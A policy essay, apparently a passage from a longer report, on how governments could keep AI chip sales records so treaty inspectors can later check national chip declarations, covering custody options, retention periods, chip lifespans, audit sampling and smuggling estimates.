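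INFCIRC/153 is stricter about confidentiality than most chip proposals. The IAEA may not share the information it collects with other states, except through limited disclosures to its board and summaries that the states concerned agree to publish. A government can also ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its premises, so that no copy leaves the country. An AI agreement could treat the addresses of military data centers the same way.

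The main weakness of this system is that inspectors start from what the government tells them. IAEA guidance describes states' declarations as the basis for verification, and the agency notes that their quality and timeliness significantly affect its efficiency. The problem would be worse for chips, because the first declarations would depend on sales from years before the agreement. If only the United States required records from 2026, inspectors in 2031 might have excellent American records but very little to audit in other countries.

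### A treaty body with two vetoes

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would create a Coalition Technical Body to receive each state's register of chips. States would give the body at least 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and would need its approval for each transfer. It could also demand chain-of-custody records while states gathered their chips into monitored sites. A Director-General would run the body for a four-year term, renewable once, under an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

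The United States and China would have reason to trust the archive because they would share control of it, and neither could change its rules alone. They also would not have to rely on the body's judgment, because it must give both of them everything it receives, unfiltered. That rule is hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that the body protect commercial and state secrets. If France or Japan joined, the United States and China would receive its full chip register, but the draft gives other members no equivalent right to see the American and Chinese registers. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA would generally have to refuse a state's request for another state's records.

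The United States or China could also use its veto to block a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) on its own territory, because the council must approve these inspections unanimously. Each country would still have its own intelligence services and its copy of the other's register. But if the register left out a site, the best remaining evidence might be old sales records, which would be much more useful if the suspected state were not the only one holding them.

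Any international custodian would also have to deal with Taiwan, where TSMC is based and which many governments do not recognize as a state. Scher and colleagues cite the precedent of nuclear inspections in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States. A similar arrangement could give inspectors access to TSMC's production records, if China accepted it.

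### A nonprofit register

Under the OHGOOD proposal, an international nonprofit called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database would hold the records. Manufacturers would send it each new chip's identifier, and the buyer would have to confirm every sale so that a seller could not invent one. Companies would report sales within about seven days, and buyers would have to name the real owners behind any shell companies. The register would also cover cloud rentals.

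A nonprofit can't force companies to report on its own, so the proposal suggests relying on a treaty, national regulators or the threat of cutting off a company's chip supply. A more original option is a refundable deposit. The chip's developer would pay perhaps 5% of the price when it produced the chip, and whoever owned the chip would get the money back in five yearly installments. For a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, returned at $400 a year. If a random check found an inaccurate entry, the owner would lose part of the deposit. An unclaimed installment would be a sign that the chip might be missing.

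The deposit is appealing because only the few companies at the top of the supply chain would have to cooperate at the start. It would probably work well on a careless data-center operator with 10,000 chips, who would have $20 million at stake, but a smuggler could treat the lost $2,000 per chip as a business expense. The payments would also stop after five years, when a chip may be moving to a second or third owner and its records are most likely to lapse.

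OHGOOD proposes making the whole register public by default, arguing that openness makes dangerous uses of chips harder to hide and builds trust. The IAEA publishes the locations of nuclear reactors, but this gives away little because power reactors are nearly impossible to hide. A public chip register would show competitors how many chips each company had bought, and could help a hostile military choose which buildings to target. The proposal lists narrower options, such as showing each government only the chips on its own territory or giving access to vetted researchers. These would protect secrets better, but states that could see only their own chips would learn nothing about their rivals'.

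A third party could also play a much smaller role, storing encrypted copies in a neutral country without being able to read them. The copies would not help inspectors if everyone with a key refused to cooperate, so someone outside the company's country would need to hold at least part of the key.

### National or international custody

The main advantage of national custody is that a single country can start it now. Only governments can order a company to record a sale and punish it for refusing, and even the IAEA depends on them for this. An international archive would need a treaty, staff and secure premises before it could receive any records. Governments are also unlikely to send such an archive the addresses of their military data centers before they know what they will get in return.

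The obvious objection is that the government under inspection would control the evidence. This matters most for chips that never had a foreign seller, such as those China makes for itself. Depositing commitments abroad deals with part of the problem. American companies could safely send theirs directly to the Chinese government, and Chinese companies could send theirs to Washington. Neither side would need to trust a neutral custodian, because each would already hold the values it needed to check the other's files. (If companies also reported the number of records behind each commitment, their rivals would learn roughly how many chips they were selling, so monthly totals might be more acceptable than daily ones.)

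Commitments cannot stop a government from destroying the records or ordering companies to falsify them from the start. An international archive would at least prevent the destruction, because no single government would control it. The records could then survive an election, a coup or an unfriendly regulator.

A shared archive could also catch mistakes early. Suppose an American seller reported shipping 2,000 chips to Malaysia and the Malaysian buyer reported receiving 1,800. The archive's staff could ask both companies about the missing 200 within weeks, while employees still remembered the shipment. If each country kept its own records, it might be 2031 before anyone compared the two figures.

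False records are as much of a problem for an international archive as for a national one. A government that can make a company falsify its books can also make it send the false version abroad, so the archive would still need inspectors and matching records from other countries. A single break-in could also expose every member's chip records. Regulators in friendly countries, such as the United States and Malaysia, could compare shipments early without an international archive.

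Until an agreement exists, national records with commitments held abroad seem best, but the regulator should not be the only holder of the records. If companies kept the originals and the regulator held encrypted copies, a government would have to destroy both sets to remove the evidence, and the commitments abroad would still prove that the records had existed. BIS would have to run an archive, but it would not have to update a live registry.

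### Moving records from national to international hands

National custody need not be permanent. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the United States and China first track their own chips and make limited declarations. Later they exchange confidential yearly reports that include the locations and capacities of their data centers. They adopt a full agreement only after testing their verification methods. Under that agreement, domestic authorities would still see the complete sales records of the previous few years, while international inspectors could check samples.

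A retention mandate could follow a similar path:

1. From the day the law takes effect, companies keep their own records, send encrypted copies to the national regulator and deposit commitments abroad.
2. While governments negotiate, each side opens a few records that the other chooses at random. This tests whether the files are readable and match the commitments.
3. When an agreement takes effect, the regulator decrypts its copies, compiles the country's list of chips and sends the serial numbers and declared sites to the international body. Customer names and prices stay at home, where inspectors can read them if something doesn't add up.
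4. After that, companies report new sales to the international body as well as to their own regulator. The older files remain in national hands unless a discrepancy gives inspectors a reason to ask for them.

The third step is the most fragile, because a government could sign the agreement and then delay opening the files. The law should therefore make the transfer automatic, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days after the agreement takes effect, and should authorize the regulator in advance to share confidential business data. A later legislature could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, so other governments would notice.

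Moving in stages also gives a state more time to cheat. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their own timetable for registering chips, which starts with the largest clusters, could give states more opportunities to hide smaller ones. For records, the risk is greatest during negotiations, when officials can see which files would be embarrassing and still have time to get rid of them. Commitments to the records therefore need to be sent abroad before serious talks begin.

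The international body should also keep whatever it receives. Under the draft treaty a state can withdraw with 12 months' notice, and the remaining members would then need the departing state's old declarations to check whether it had given up all its chips.

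## How long the records must be kept

The law has to set a date after which whoever holds the records may delete them. The right date depends on when inspectors will need the records and how long the chips keep working.

### From the sale to the end of the first count

A record has to survive from the sale until an agreement takes effect. It then has to last while inspectors settle the baseline, which means resolving the differences between a state's first declaration and the records:

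years of retention = (year the agreement takes effect − year of sale) + years of baseline checks

If an American company exported a chip in January 2023, the five-year export rule lets it delete the record in January 2028. But if an agreement takes effect in January 2032 and the baseline checks last two years, inspectors will need the record until January 2034, 11 years after the export. Even a ten-year rule would let the company delete it in January 2033, halfway through the checks.

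Nobody knows when an agreement will take effect, if one ever does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their draft treaty does not yet exist. With two years of checks, the required period varies a lot with the date:

| Agreement takes effect (January) | Years needed for a chip sold in January 2023 | Years needed for a chip sold in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 8 | 4 |
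| 2032 | 11 | 7 |
| 2036 | 15 | 11 |
| 2040 | 19 | 15 |

Past weapons agreements suggest how long an AI treaty might take. A United Nations panel recommended a study on marking small arms in 1997, and the General Assembly adopted an agreement on tracing them in December 2005, according to Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006). That agreement applied at once because it was politically rather than legally binding. Treaties take longer to start. States concluded the *Arms Trade Treaty* in April 2013, but it took effect only in December 2014, after 50 of them had ratified it. If an AI treaty took eight years from the end of 2026 to negotiate and another 21 months to take effect, it would start in September 2036. Inspectors would then need the January 2023 record for almost 16 years. A frightening accident could speed up the process considerably.

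The two years of checks are also a guess. The treaty notes published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that argues against building superintelligent AI, estimate that governments could locate large data centers in days or weeks. Moving chips into monitored sites would take longer because states might have to build space for them. Clusters of fewer than 100 chips would be quite difficult to find, according to the notes. Inspectors would probably rely most on old sales records in those cases.

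An agreement could remove this uncertainty by banning all deletion of the records from the day states sign it. The retention law would then only need to preserve the records until that day. The ban should outlast the baseline checks, because Scher and colleagues expect that a halt on superintelligence might last decades, and an undeclared chip could turn up at any time during it.

### How long AI chips keep working

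If AI chips wore out within three years, as some critics of the industry believe, few of the chips sold in 2023 would still work in 2032, and their records would hardly matter. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy center (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years and cites an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces this estimate to a social media post by an anonymous investor. The post seems to quote an interview from a service that pays insiders to answer investors' questions, and such services reward people for sounding sure of themselves.

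Companies that run these chips report much longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that Google's and Microsoft's clouds retired three older Nvidia models (the K80, V100 and P100) between seven and nine years after launch. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* draws the same conclusion from Microsoft's retirement notices. These figures count from each model's launch, so a chip installed two years later served two years less. But chips retired from a cloud aren't necessarily scrapped, and someone else may still be using some of them.

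The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, is still in demand. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February that it had never retired an A100 server, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). In August the cloud company CoreWeave disclosed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. Nvidia's chief executive now puts a chip's life at eight years or more, according to *A GPU már nem amortizálódik, hanem felértékelődik* (2026), from the Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu. All these companies benefit if investors believe that chips last, but CoreWeave's signed contract is better evidence than the executives' statements.

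When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or their memory stopped the work 220 times in 54 days. That is about nine stoppages per hundred chips a year, which people often misreport as a 9% failure rate. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors. The better data come from Delta, the supercomputer behind the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Its operators replaced six cards, or 0.36% of the A100s and 0.82% of the H100s a year.

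However, Delta's chips were used fairly lightly. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that Delta's A100s were busy about half the time and its newly installed H100s only 20% of the time. A commercial AI data center would probably use its chips more heavily. Still, Zeoli reports that a US national laboratory kept its 27,756 V100s busy more than 80% of the time for five and a half years, and only 0.4% of them ever had a memory error that the chip could not correct itself.

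Other sources give much higher rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, mentions that IBM's AI clusters had hardware failures at a rate of 2–5% a month. Many of these needed repair by the vendor, but repaired chips can be used again, so this rate doesn't show how many chips IBM lost permanently. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that about 30% of computing hardware fails each year, based on the Titan supercomputer (2012–2019), whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average. Goedecke reads the Titan data more favorably, noting that over 95% of the chips in the best-cooled section survived three years. Both may be right, because heat shortened the lives of the chips higher up.

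Even the pessimistic failure rates leave enough working chips to matter for a retention law. The table assumes that a million H100s went into service in January 2023 and that a fixed share failed permanently each year. It shows how many would still work in January 2034, when the baseline checks in the example end.

| Permanent failures a year | Share working after 11 years | Chips left from a million |
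|---|---|---|
| 0.82% (H100s at Delta) | 91% | about 910,000 |
| 9% (Meta's stoppages, misread as failures) | 35% | about 350,000 |
| 30% (*GATE*) | 2% | about 20,000 |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high, since old electronics tend to fail more often. But 20,000 H100s would still be more than a thousand times the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

A chip's accounting life, the period over which a company spreads its cost, is a poor guide to how long records must be kept. Large cloud companies use five or six years, and one shortened its period from six years to five in January 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. The investor Michael Burry thinks these periods are too long, and estimates that big technology companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to Fortune (2025). *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026)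 argues that the accounting isn't proved right just because old chips still work. A company can also keep using a chip, or sell it, after writing its value down to zero, so a law that let records expire with the accounting life would allow companies to discard them around the time many chips are resold.

Owners may also switch off working chips that are no longer profitable to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* predicted this for H100s, because newer chips do far more work per unit of electricity. It noted that renting an H100 had cost more than $8 an hour at the peak and only $2.10 in December 2025. Rents have risen since then, and the index that Zeoli uses stood at $2.75 in September. A six-year-old A100 costs about $0.40 an hour to run and rents for $1.02 to $1.58. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's newer B200s are reselling for 158% of their original price. Rajgopal cautions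 that the market for used AI chips is thin and a snapshot of prices can mislead in either direction.

A crash in chip prices would not make the records less useful. It would put many old chips up for sale at once, often through brokers with poor paperwork. A state hiding chips also would not care whether the chips could earn a profit, especially if an agreement had made new ones hard to get.

### A fixed period or the life of the chip

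The simplest rule is a fixed period, such as 20 years from the sale. Each company can work out its deletion date without knowing what happened to the chip. But lawmakers have to guess how long chips will last. The rule would make companies keep records of chips scrapped long ago and let them delete records of old chips that still work.

The alternative is to keep each record until perhaps five years after someone certifies that the chip has been destroyed. This fits the purpose better, since a chip's history matters for as long as the chip might run. But it is hard to administer. If a recycler in Brazil shreds a chip in 2035, the distributor that sold it in 2026 won't know unless someone tells it. A lost or stolen chip would never get a certificate, so companies would have to keep its records forever.

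This rule gives people another reason to forge certificates. A false certificate already takes a chip out of the count, and it would also start the countdown to deleting the evidence, so the margin has to be long enough for inspectors to catch the fraud.

Under either rule, delivery and destruction records can expire at different times, which could make the count wrong. Suppose vendors deliver a million chips to a country and owners there scrap 60,000. The country should have 940,000 left. If the vendors later delete the delivery records of the scrapped chips, the files show only 940,000 deliveries. An inspector who then subtracted the 60,000 destruction certificates would expect 880,000 chips, and the state could hide 60,000. To avoid this, inspectors should subtract a certificate only when they also have a delivery record with the same serial number.

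Combining the two rules would probably work best. Sellers would keep each record for 20 years from the sale. Whoever has the chip would keep its records while they have it and for 20 years after it leaves, because the holder always knows whether the chip is still there. A cloud company that installed a server in 2026 and sold it in 2032 would keep the file until 2052. For a chip sold in January 2027, the seller's record would last long enough for any agreement that took effect by January 2045, with two years left for checks. Twenty years is a judgment, not a calculation, but erring on the long side is safer because a later legislature can shorten the period but can't recover discarded records.

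### What other regimes chose, and why

Three existing regimes show how governments have set such periods.

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013) requires states, not companies, to keep records of the arms exports they authorize, or of the actual exports, for at least ten years. The treaty encourages states to record details such as the quantity, value, model and end user, but its list does not include serial numbers. The treaty also gives no reason for the ten-year minimum.

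The United Nations' 2005 *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* illicit small arms, usually called the International Tracing Instrument, is more demanding. It asks states to keep records indefinitely where possible. Otherwise, they must make sure that manufacturing records last at least 30 years and all other records, including import and export records, at least 20. When a company closes, its records go to the state.

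According to Small Arms Survey, an earlier UN protocol on firearms required records to be kept for only ten years. Many delegations argued that this was too short, because a well-maintained weapon can last for decades. This is the closest precedent for chips, since the negotiators started from how long the item would work. Their longer period for manufacturing records also makes sense for chips, because production records set the total that all later records have to add up to, and only a few companies would have to keep them.

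OFAC's *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025) raised the period for keeping American sanctions records from five years to ten, starting on March 12, 2025. OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, made the change because Congress had doubled the limitation period, the time the government has to bring a case after a violation.

| Regime | Minimum period | Reason | A record from January 2023 lasts until |
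|---|---|---|---|
| Arms Trade Treaty | 10 years | None given | January 2033 |
| Tracing Instrument, manufacturing records | 30 years | Weapons last for decades | January 2053 |
| Tracing Instrument, other records | 20 years | Weapons last for decades | January 2043 |
| US sanctions | 10 years | Limitation period | January 2033 |

An inspector in 2032 would use the record of a 2026 sale to find out where the chip is now, not to punish anyone for the sale, which was probably legal. The deadline for prosecution therefore doesn't affect how long the record is needed. Matching retention to a limitation period makes sense for law enforcement, because prosecutors can't use the evidence after the deadline and there is little point in making companies store it. If verification records followed the same rule, their retention period would also change whenever Congress changed the limitation period,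 for reasons unrelated to chips.

### The case against keeping records for decades

Companies usually complain first about storage. When OFAC doubled its record-keeping period, one commenter asked for a delay so that companies could buy more storage and change their systems. OFAC refused, saying companies had already had enough time. Storage is a weak objection for chip records, because tens of millions of them fit on a memory stick. Keeping them readable for 20 years as software changes and staff leave is more of a burden.

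The risk of a breach is more serious, because thieves have four times as long to steal a file kept for 20 years as one kept for five. Some of the contents become harmless with age, since a competitor would learn little in 2045 from the price of an H100 in 2026. But the address of a military data center could still be sensitive, because buildings tend to outlast the chips inside them. Companies could reduce the risk by moving records offline after a few years, when they no longer need them for warranties or repairs.

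Data-protection law can also require deletion. Another commenter told OFAC that an EU directive against money laundering makes banks delete transaction records five years after a customer relationship ends, because European authorities treat the records as personal data. A European bank also subject to OFAC's ten-year rule would then have to break one of the two. OFAC kept its rule anyway and said only that it considers conflicts between laws when it assesses apparent violations.

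The directive doesn't apply to chip sellers, and most chip records are about companies, which data-protection law generally doesn't cover. But some records may name a person, such as the employee who signed for a delivery or a hobbyist who bought a single H100. The easiest solution is to collect only what inspectors need. For example, a delivery record can give the signer's job title instead of a name. The record-keeping law could also set a shorter period for individual buyers, though inspectors would then lose track of a few chips.

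If a company has already published a cryptographic commitment to a record, deleting a name from the record changes its hash, so the record no longer matches the commitment. To avoid this, the company can hash each field separately with its own salt, then combine those hashes into the hash of the whole record. It can later delete a name and its salt but keep the field's hash. An inspector can still check every other field against the commitment, and nobody can work out the name from the hash.

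### Saving the files that exist now

A permanent rule takes time to write, and companies can discard old records in the meantime. For example, Congress lengthened the limitation period for sanctions violations on April 24, 2024, and the extension covered any violation after April 24, 2019, according to Baker Botts, a law firm. But the longer record-keeping rule did not start until March 12, 2025. A company could therefore apparently have discarded its records of a May 2019 transaction in May 2024, although the government could still prosecute the company over it until May 2029.

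That change only extended the retention period from five years to ten, and it still took almost 11 months to take effect. A chip mandate would be far more complicated. If Congress passed one in June 2027 and it took effect just as quickly, it would start in May 2028. By then, exporters would already be free to delete their records from early 2023.

A preservation order could cover the gap by forbidding companies to destroy the chip records they already have. It could take effect the day the government announced it. Companies would not have to create new records, fill in missing serial numbers or change their formats, so regulators would not need to settle those details first. For exports, BIS could probably get much the same result by requesting the records under its existing rules. Domestic sales mostly fall outside those rules, so preserving records of them would require an act of Congress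 or the companies' consent.

An order can't add serial numbers to an old invoice that lacks them, but a permanent rule would require the distributor to record them for future sales.

The order should be specific, since a company told to keep "everything about chips" might have to stop deleting any email. It could name the chip models, the dates and the documents that matter most: invoices, packing lists, warehouse scans, repair tickets and inventories. Companies would have to switch off automatic deletion for those files. They should also register a commitment to the files' contents within a few weeks, because a ban on destroying records does little good if a company can secretly edit them.

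The order also needs an end date, perhaps three years away, so that it does not become permanent by neglect. When the permanent rule takes effect, it should cover the records already preserved. If Congress hasn't passed that rule before the order expires, the government would have to renew the order. Otherwise, companies could delete several years of records the day it ends.

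## How inspectors would check declarations against the records

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives each state 120 days to find every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, move them into declared facilities and submit its register. The state then updates the register every 90 days. To check that the first register is complete, governments would collect sales records covering "the previous few years" from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, smaller chip companies such as Cerebras, and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. International inspectors could spot-check samples of these records.

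Scher and colleagues expect these records to help expose even classified government projects, which probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. They rate supply-chain records as very useful to international inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100s, but to a government searching its own territory only for clusters of at least 1,000. They don't explain the difference, but international inspectors have fewer alternatives because they can't run sting operations or send the police.

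The draft doesn't define "few", and if it means five years, an agreement that started in 2032 would not cover sales made in 2026. The accompanying timetable also allows two years, not 120 days, to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. An honest state's first register could therefore be incomplete, and inspectors should expect some discrepancies.

### The balance

Inspectors would begin with a subtraction:

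unaccounted stock = chips received − recorded exports − certified destruction − chips declared

Suppose the records show that companies in a country received 1,000,000 H100s, exported 60,000 and destroyed 20,000. The country should have 920,000 left, but it declares 895,000:

1,000,000 − 60,000 − 20,000 − 895,000 = 25,000

The 25,000 missing chips are only 2.5% of the deliveries, but a training run using all of them could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. An H100 can perform 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that capacity. At that rate, 25,000 H100s perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and would reach the limit in about 101,000 seconds. This assumes the chips are in one place with fast connections. They would be much less useful for a single training run if they were scattered among hundreds of small buildings.

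An honest state could have the same gap if its vendors had overcounted deliveries by 2.5%. Totals alone aren't enough to tell sloppy bookkeeping from a hidden data center, but serial numbers can help. Inspectors could look up the last entry for each of the 25,000 missing chips. Perhaps 8,000 went back to a server maker under warranty without anyone recording the return, and 5,000 were on trucks on the day of the count. If 9,000 of the remaining 12,000 passed through the same reseller, inspectors could visit that reseller first.

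Serial numbers can also reveal hidden chips even when the totals match. Suppose the state hides the 25,000 chips and declares 25,000 smuggled ones in their place. Its declaration rises to 920,000 and the unaccounted stock falls to zero. But comparing the serial numbers would show 25,000 delivered chips that the state did not declare, and 25,000 declared chips that no seller recorded delivering there.

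A state that wanted to close the gap dishonestly could falsify any of the four numbers:

| Number | False entry that would hide chips | Who could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips received | A delivery left out | The seller, the carrier and the factories |
| Recorded exports | A sale abroad that never happened | The supposed buyer and its customs service |
| Certified destruction | A certificate for a working chip | An inspector who watched the destruction |
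| Chips declared | A chip listed at a site where it isn't | An inspector who visits the site |

Export figures can also be too low. In Juniewicz's comparison of trade data for 2024–25, China recorded imports of $3.2 billion of servers that were missing from Malaysia's export figures. An inspector who used Malaysia's figures would count those servers as still in Malaysia. Inspectors therefore can't tell from unaccounted stock which country the chips are in.

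### Comparing records along the supply chain

The number of chips received matters most, because every other number is subtracted from it. It is also the number that the most companies can confirm. Suppose each chip contains one die and six stacks of memory, and each server holds eight chips. To erase 25,000 chips from the records completely, a forger would have to change:

- 25,000 working dies in the foundry's records, probably in Taiwan
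- 150,000 memory stacks in the records of SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron
- 25,000 finished chips at the packaging firm
- 3,125 servers at the server maker
- 25,000 boards in the operator's installation records

The altered figures would also have to match payments, shipping papers and each company's accounts. A state could order an operator on its territory to delete entries, but it would need accomplices or hackers to change the records of a memory maker in South Korea.

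Even honest records won't match exactly, because some chips fail during packaging. Suppose memory makers delivered 6.18 million stacks for this model, enough for 1,030,000 chips, and the packaging firm recorded 1,000,000 finished chips. If its test results show that 1% failed, it should have finished about 1,020,000. The memory for the other 20,000 may be in a warehouse, where an inspector could look for it. If it isn't there, somebody may have made 20,000 chips without recording them.

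The comparison is much weaker for chips that China designs and makes itself, but for now these are a small share of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's share to shrink if the company can't get foreign memory. Where Chinese chips contain imported memory, the foreign supplier's sales would give inspectors at least one count that Beijing doesn't control.

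### Sampling in both directions

Inspectors can compare full lists of serial numbers without sampling, because a computer can check two lists of a million against each other in seconds. They need samples when a check takes human work, such as opening a server, or when a state lets foreigners see only part of its files.

Inspectors can work from records to chips by picking a delivery at random from the sellers' records and asking the state to show the chip or prove that it left the country or was destroyed. This finds chips that somebody diverted, resold without a record or moved to a secret site. The sample has to come from the sellers' delivery records because the state would have left any hidden chips out of its own register.

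Inspectors can also start with the chips. They choose a server in a data center, read the identifiers on the chips inside and look them up in the records. This finds chips that entered the country without paperwork, or whose last recorded owner was somewhere else. It can't find chips at sites inspectors don't know about.

A customs search in June 2026 worked in this second direction. Officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport inspected a shipment of 72 servers declared as computer parts and found AI chips worth about $13 million that the paperwork did not mention, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). With serial-level records, investigators could ask the manufacturer who first bought the servers and trace later sales from there.

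The number of checks inspectors need depends on how much cheating they want to catch. As in an audit for missing records, if 1% of entries are false, 300 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, because the chance that all 300 miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The table applies the same calculation to a country with records of a million H100s. It also shows how quickly the hidden chips could reach the draft's training limit at 40% utilization.

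| Hidden chips | Share of the records | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 2.5% | about 120 | 28 hours |
| 10,000 | 1% | about 300 | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000 | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.01% | about 30,000 | 10 months |

The size of the country barely affects these numbers. Three hundred checks work about as well on ten million records as on one million if the share of false entries is the same.

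Inspectors should pick 300 chips in 300 different servers, because a smuggler usually takes whole servers. If they instead checked all eight chips in each of 38 servers, they would examine 304 chips but have only about a 32% chance of finding a falsely declared server if 1% of the servers were false. The state also must not be able to predict which chips will be checked, or it could move real chips to wherever the inspectors were going.

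Honest mistakes are a harder problem. If clerks had mistyped 0.5% of the serial numbers, an honest state would have a 78% chance of at least one mismatch in 300 checks. One mismatch would therefore be a reason to ask questions, but not evidence of a violation. To judge whether five or ten mismatches were suspicious, inspectors would need to know the normal error rate. They could learn it only by testing real records, preferably before an agreement depends on them.

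### Why paper checks rate poorly

Avellar and Grunewald describe how auditors could sample the paperwork for chip exports. The auditor picks chips at random and follows each one from the manufacturer to the final data center. The auditor first compares the export license with the invoice, the purchase order and the buyer's statement of how it will use the chips, to see whether the companies, quantities and destinations agree. The auditor then uses the carrier's and warehouse's records to check that the goods moved as declared. Avellar and Grunewald think language models could do much of the reading.

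They still rate the effectiveness of these checks as "low", which they define as able to flag problems but beatable by a moderately resourced adversary acting alone. The researchers based their ratings on judgment, not tests. They think the method's most practical use is to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries aren't selling directly to prohibited customers.

The rating might be too low for an agreement that let inspectors obtain the seller's, carrier's and buyer's files separately. A company acting alone can forge its own invoice, but it needs accomplices to change the other companies' files. But a government could order every company on its territory to join the forgery, which few smugglers could do. Documentation checks would therefore probably deserve a better rating for chips that crossed a border between rival states, and no better than "low" for chips that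 never left one country.

### Labels and identities

Accurate paperwork doesn't prove that the equipment in a rack is genuine. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that thousands of dummy servers with serial-number stickers later fooled a US Commerce Department audit. The indictment doesn't establish that this happened, but if the account is right, an inspector who only read labels would have counted every missing server as present and found no unaccounted stock.

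Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should test whether the equipment works, examine the labels for tampering and check the identity of the people who show them around. The identity check matters because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The two also suggest reading serial numbers as a first screen and then confirming a chip's identity by attestation, which uses the chip's secret key.

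Attestation isn't perfect either, because someone might extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognizing each chip by small differences in its hardware instead. Their method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but it isn't clear that the method would work as well on a million chips of the same model. An inspector would also need an earlier fingerprint for comparison, so somebody would have to take one at the factory or on a first visit and keep it with the chip's other records.

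Inspectors could also have chips sent to them. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or similar office. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. BIS could lend the owner a replacement while its staff examined the original.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as "high", but researchers at CSET disagree. Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the center's study of chip tracking, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and location checks based on signal timing currently meet its standards. Mail-in inspections fall short on security. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could send a replica, or a different chip with the right serial number attached. The method would be more convincing if the embassy also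 switched on each chip and checked its key. It would also need an exemption from the 14-day notice rule in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### What records reveal about diverted chips

Smuggling before an agreement would make the first balance much harder to settle. Tavenner cites an estimate from a statistical model that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and news investigations have exposed over ten schemes, but nobody knows how many others went unnoticed. Feldgoise says it matters greatly whether 50% or 90% of smuggling is hidden.

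Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. The first starts with the about 157,000 chips that investigators and journalists say left legitimate sales channels. It then adjusts for false allegations and for undetected cases, assuming that about a quarter of diversion is detected. That assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively.

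Combining the two methods gives about 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. In physical chips, the central estimate is about 466,000, with a range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The two methods agree fairly well, but they share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Sellers recorded delivering these chips to companies in countries such as Malaysia, so the chips would be missing from those countries' declarations. China's recorded deliveries would not include them, so China could declare every chip it officially received, show no gap in its balance, and still have hundreds of thousands more. Inspectors would therefore have to work out the balance for all countries together, and look for Malaysia's missing serial numbers in China as well as in Malaysia. If a transit country stayed outside the agreement, inspectors might not know that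 its chips were missing.

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, provides a real example of this calculation. Epoch AI cites Bloomberg's reporting that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment at several sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000, around 50,000 fewer. The remaining chips might have been in storage, in transit or at another site, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China. Inspectors could identify the missing chips by comparing lists of serial numbers for the imports and the equipment, but no such lists are public.

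Inspectors can sometimes spot diversion without serial numbers by checking whether a buyer could house and power the chips it bought. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the company receiving the servers couldn't store or use as many as it bought. A site with 25,000 H100s needs roughly 25 megawatts of power. If records show that many chips were delivered to a company whose only data center can draw 5 megawatts, most of them must be switched off or somewhere else.

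Other public records are more useful for identifying routes and buyers than for estimating totals. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts and routed them through companies without the relevant credentials. Trade records also showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

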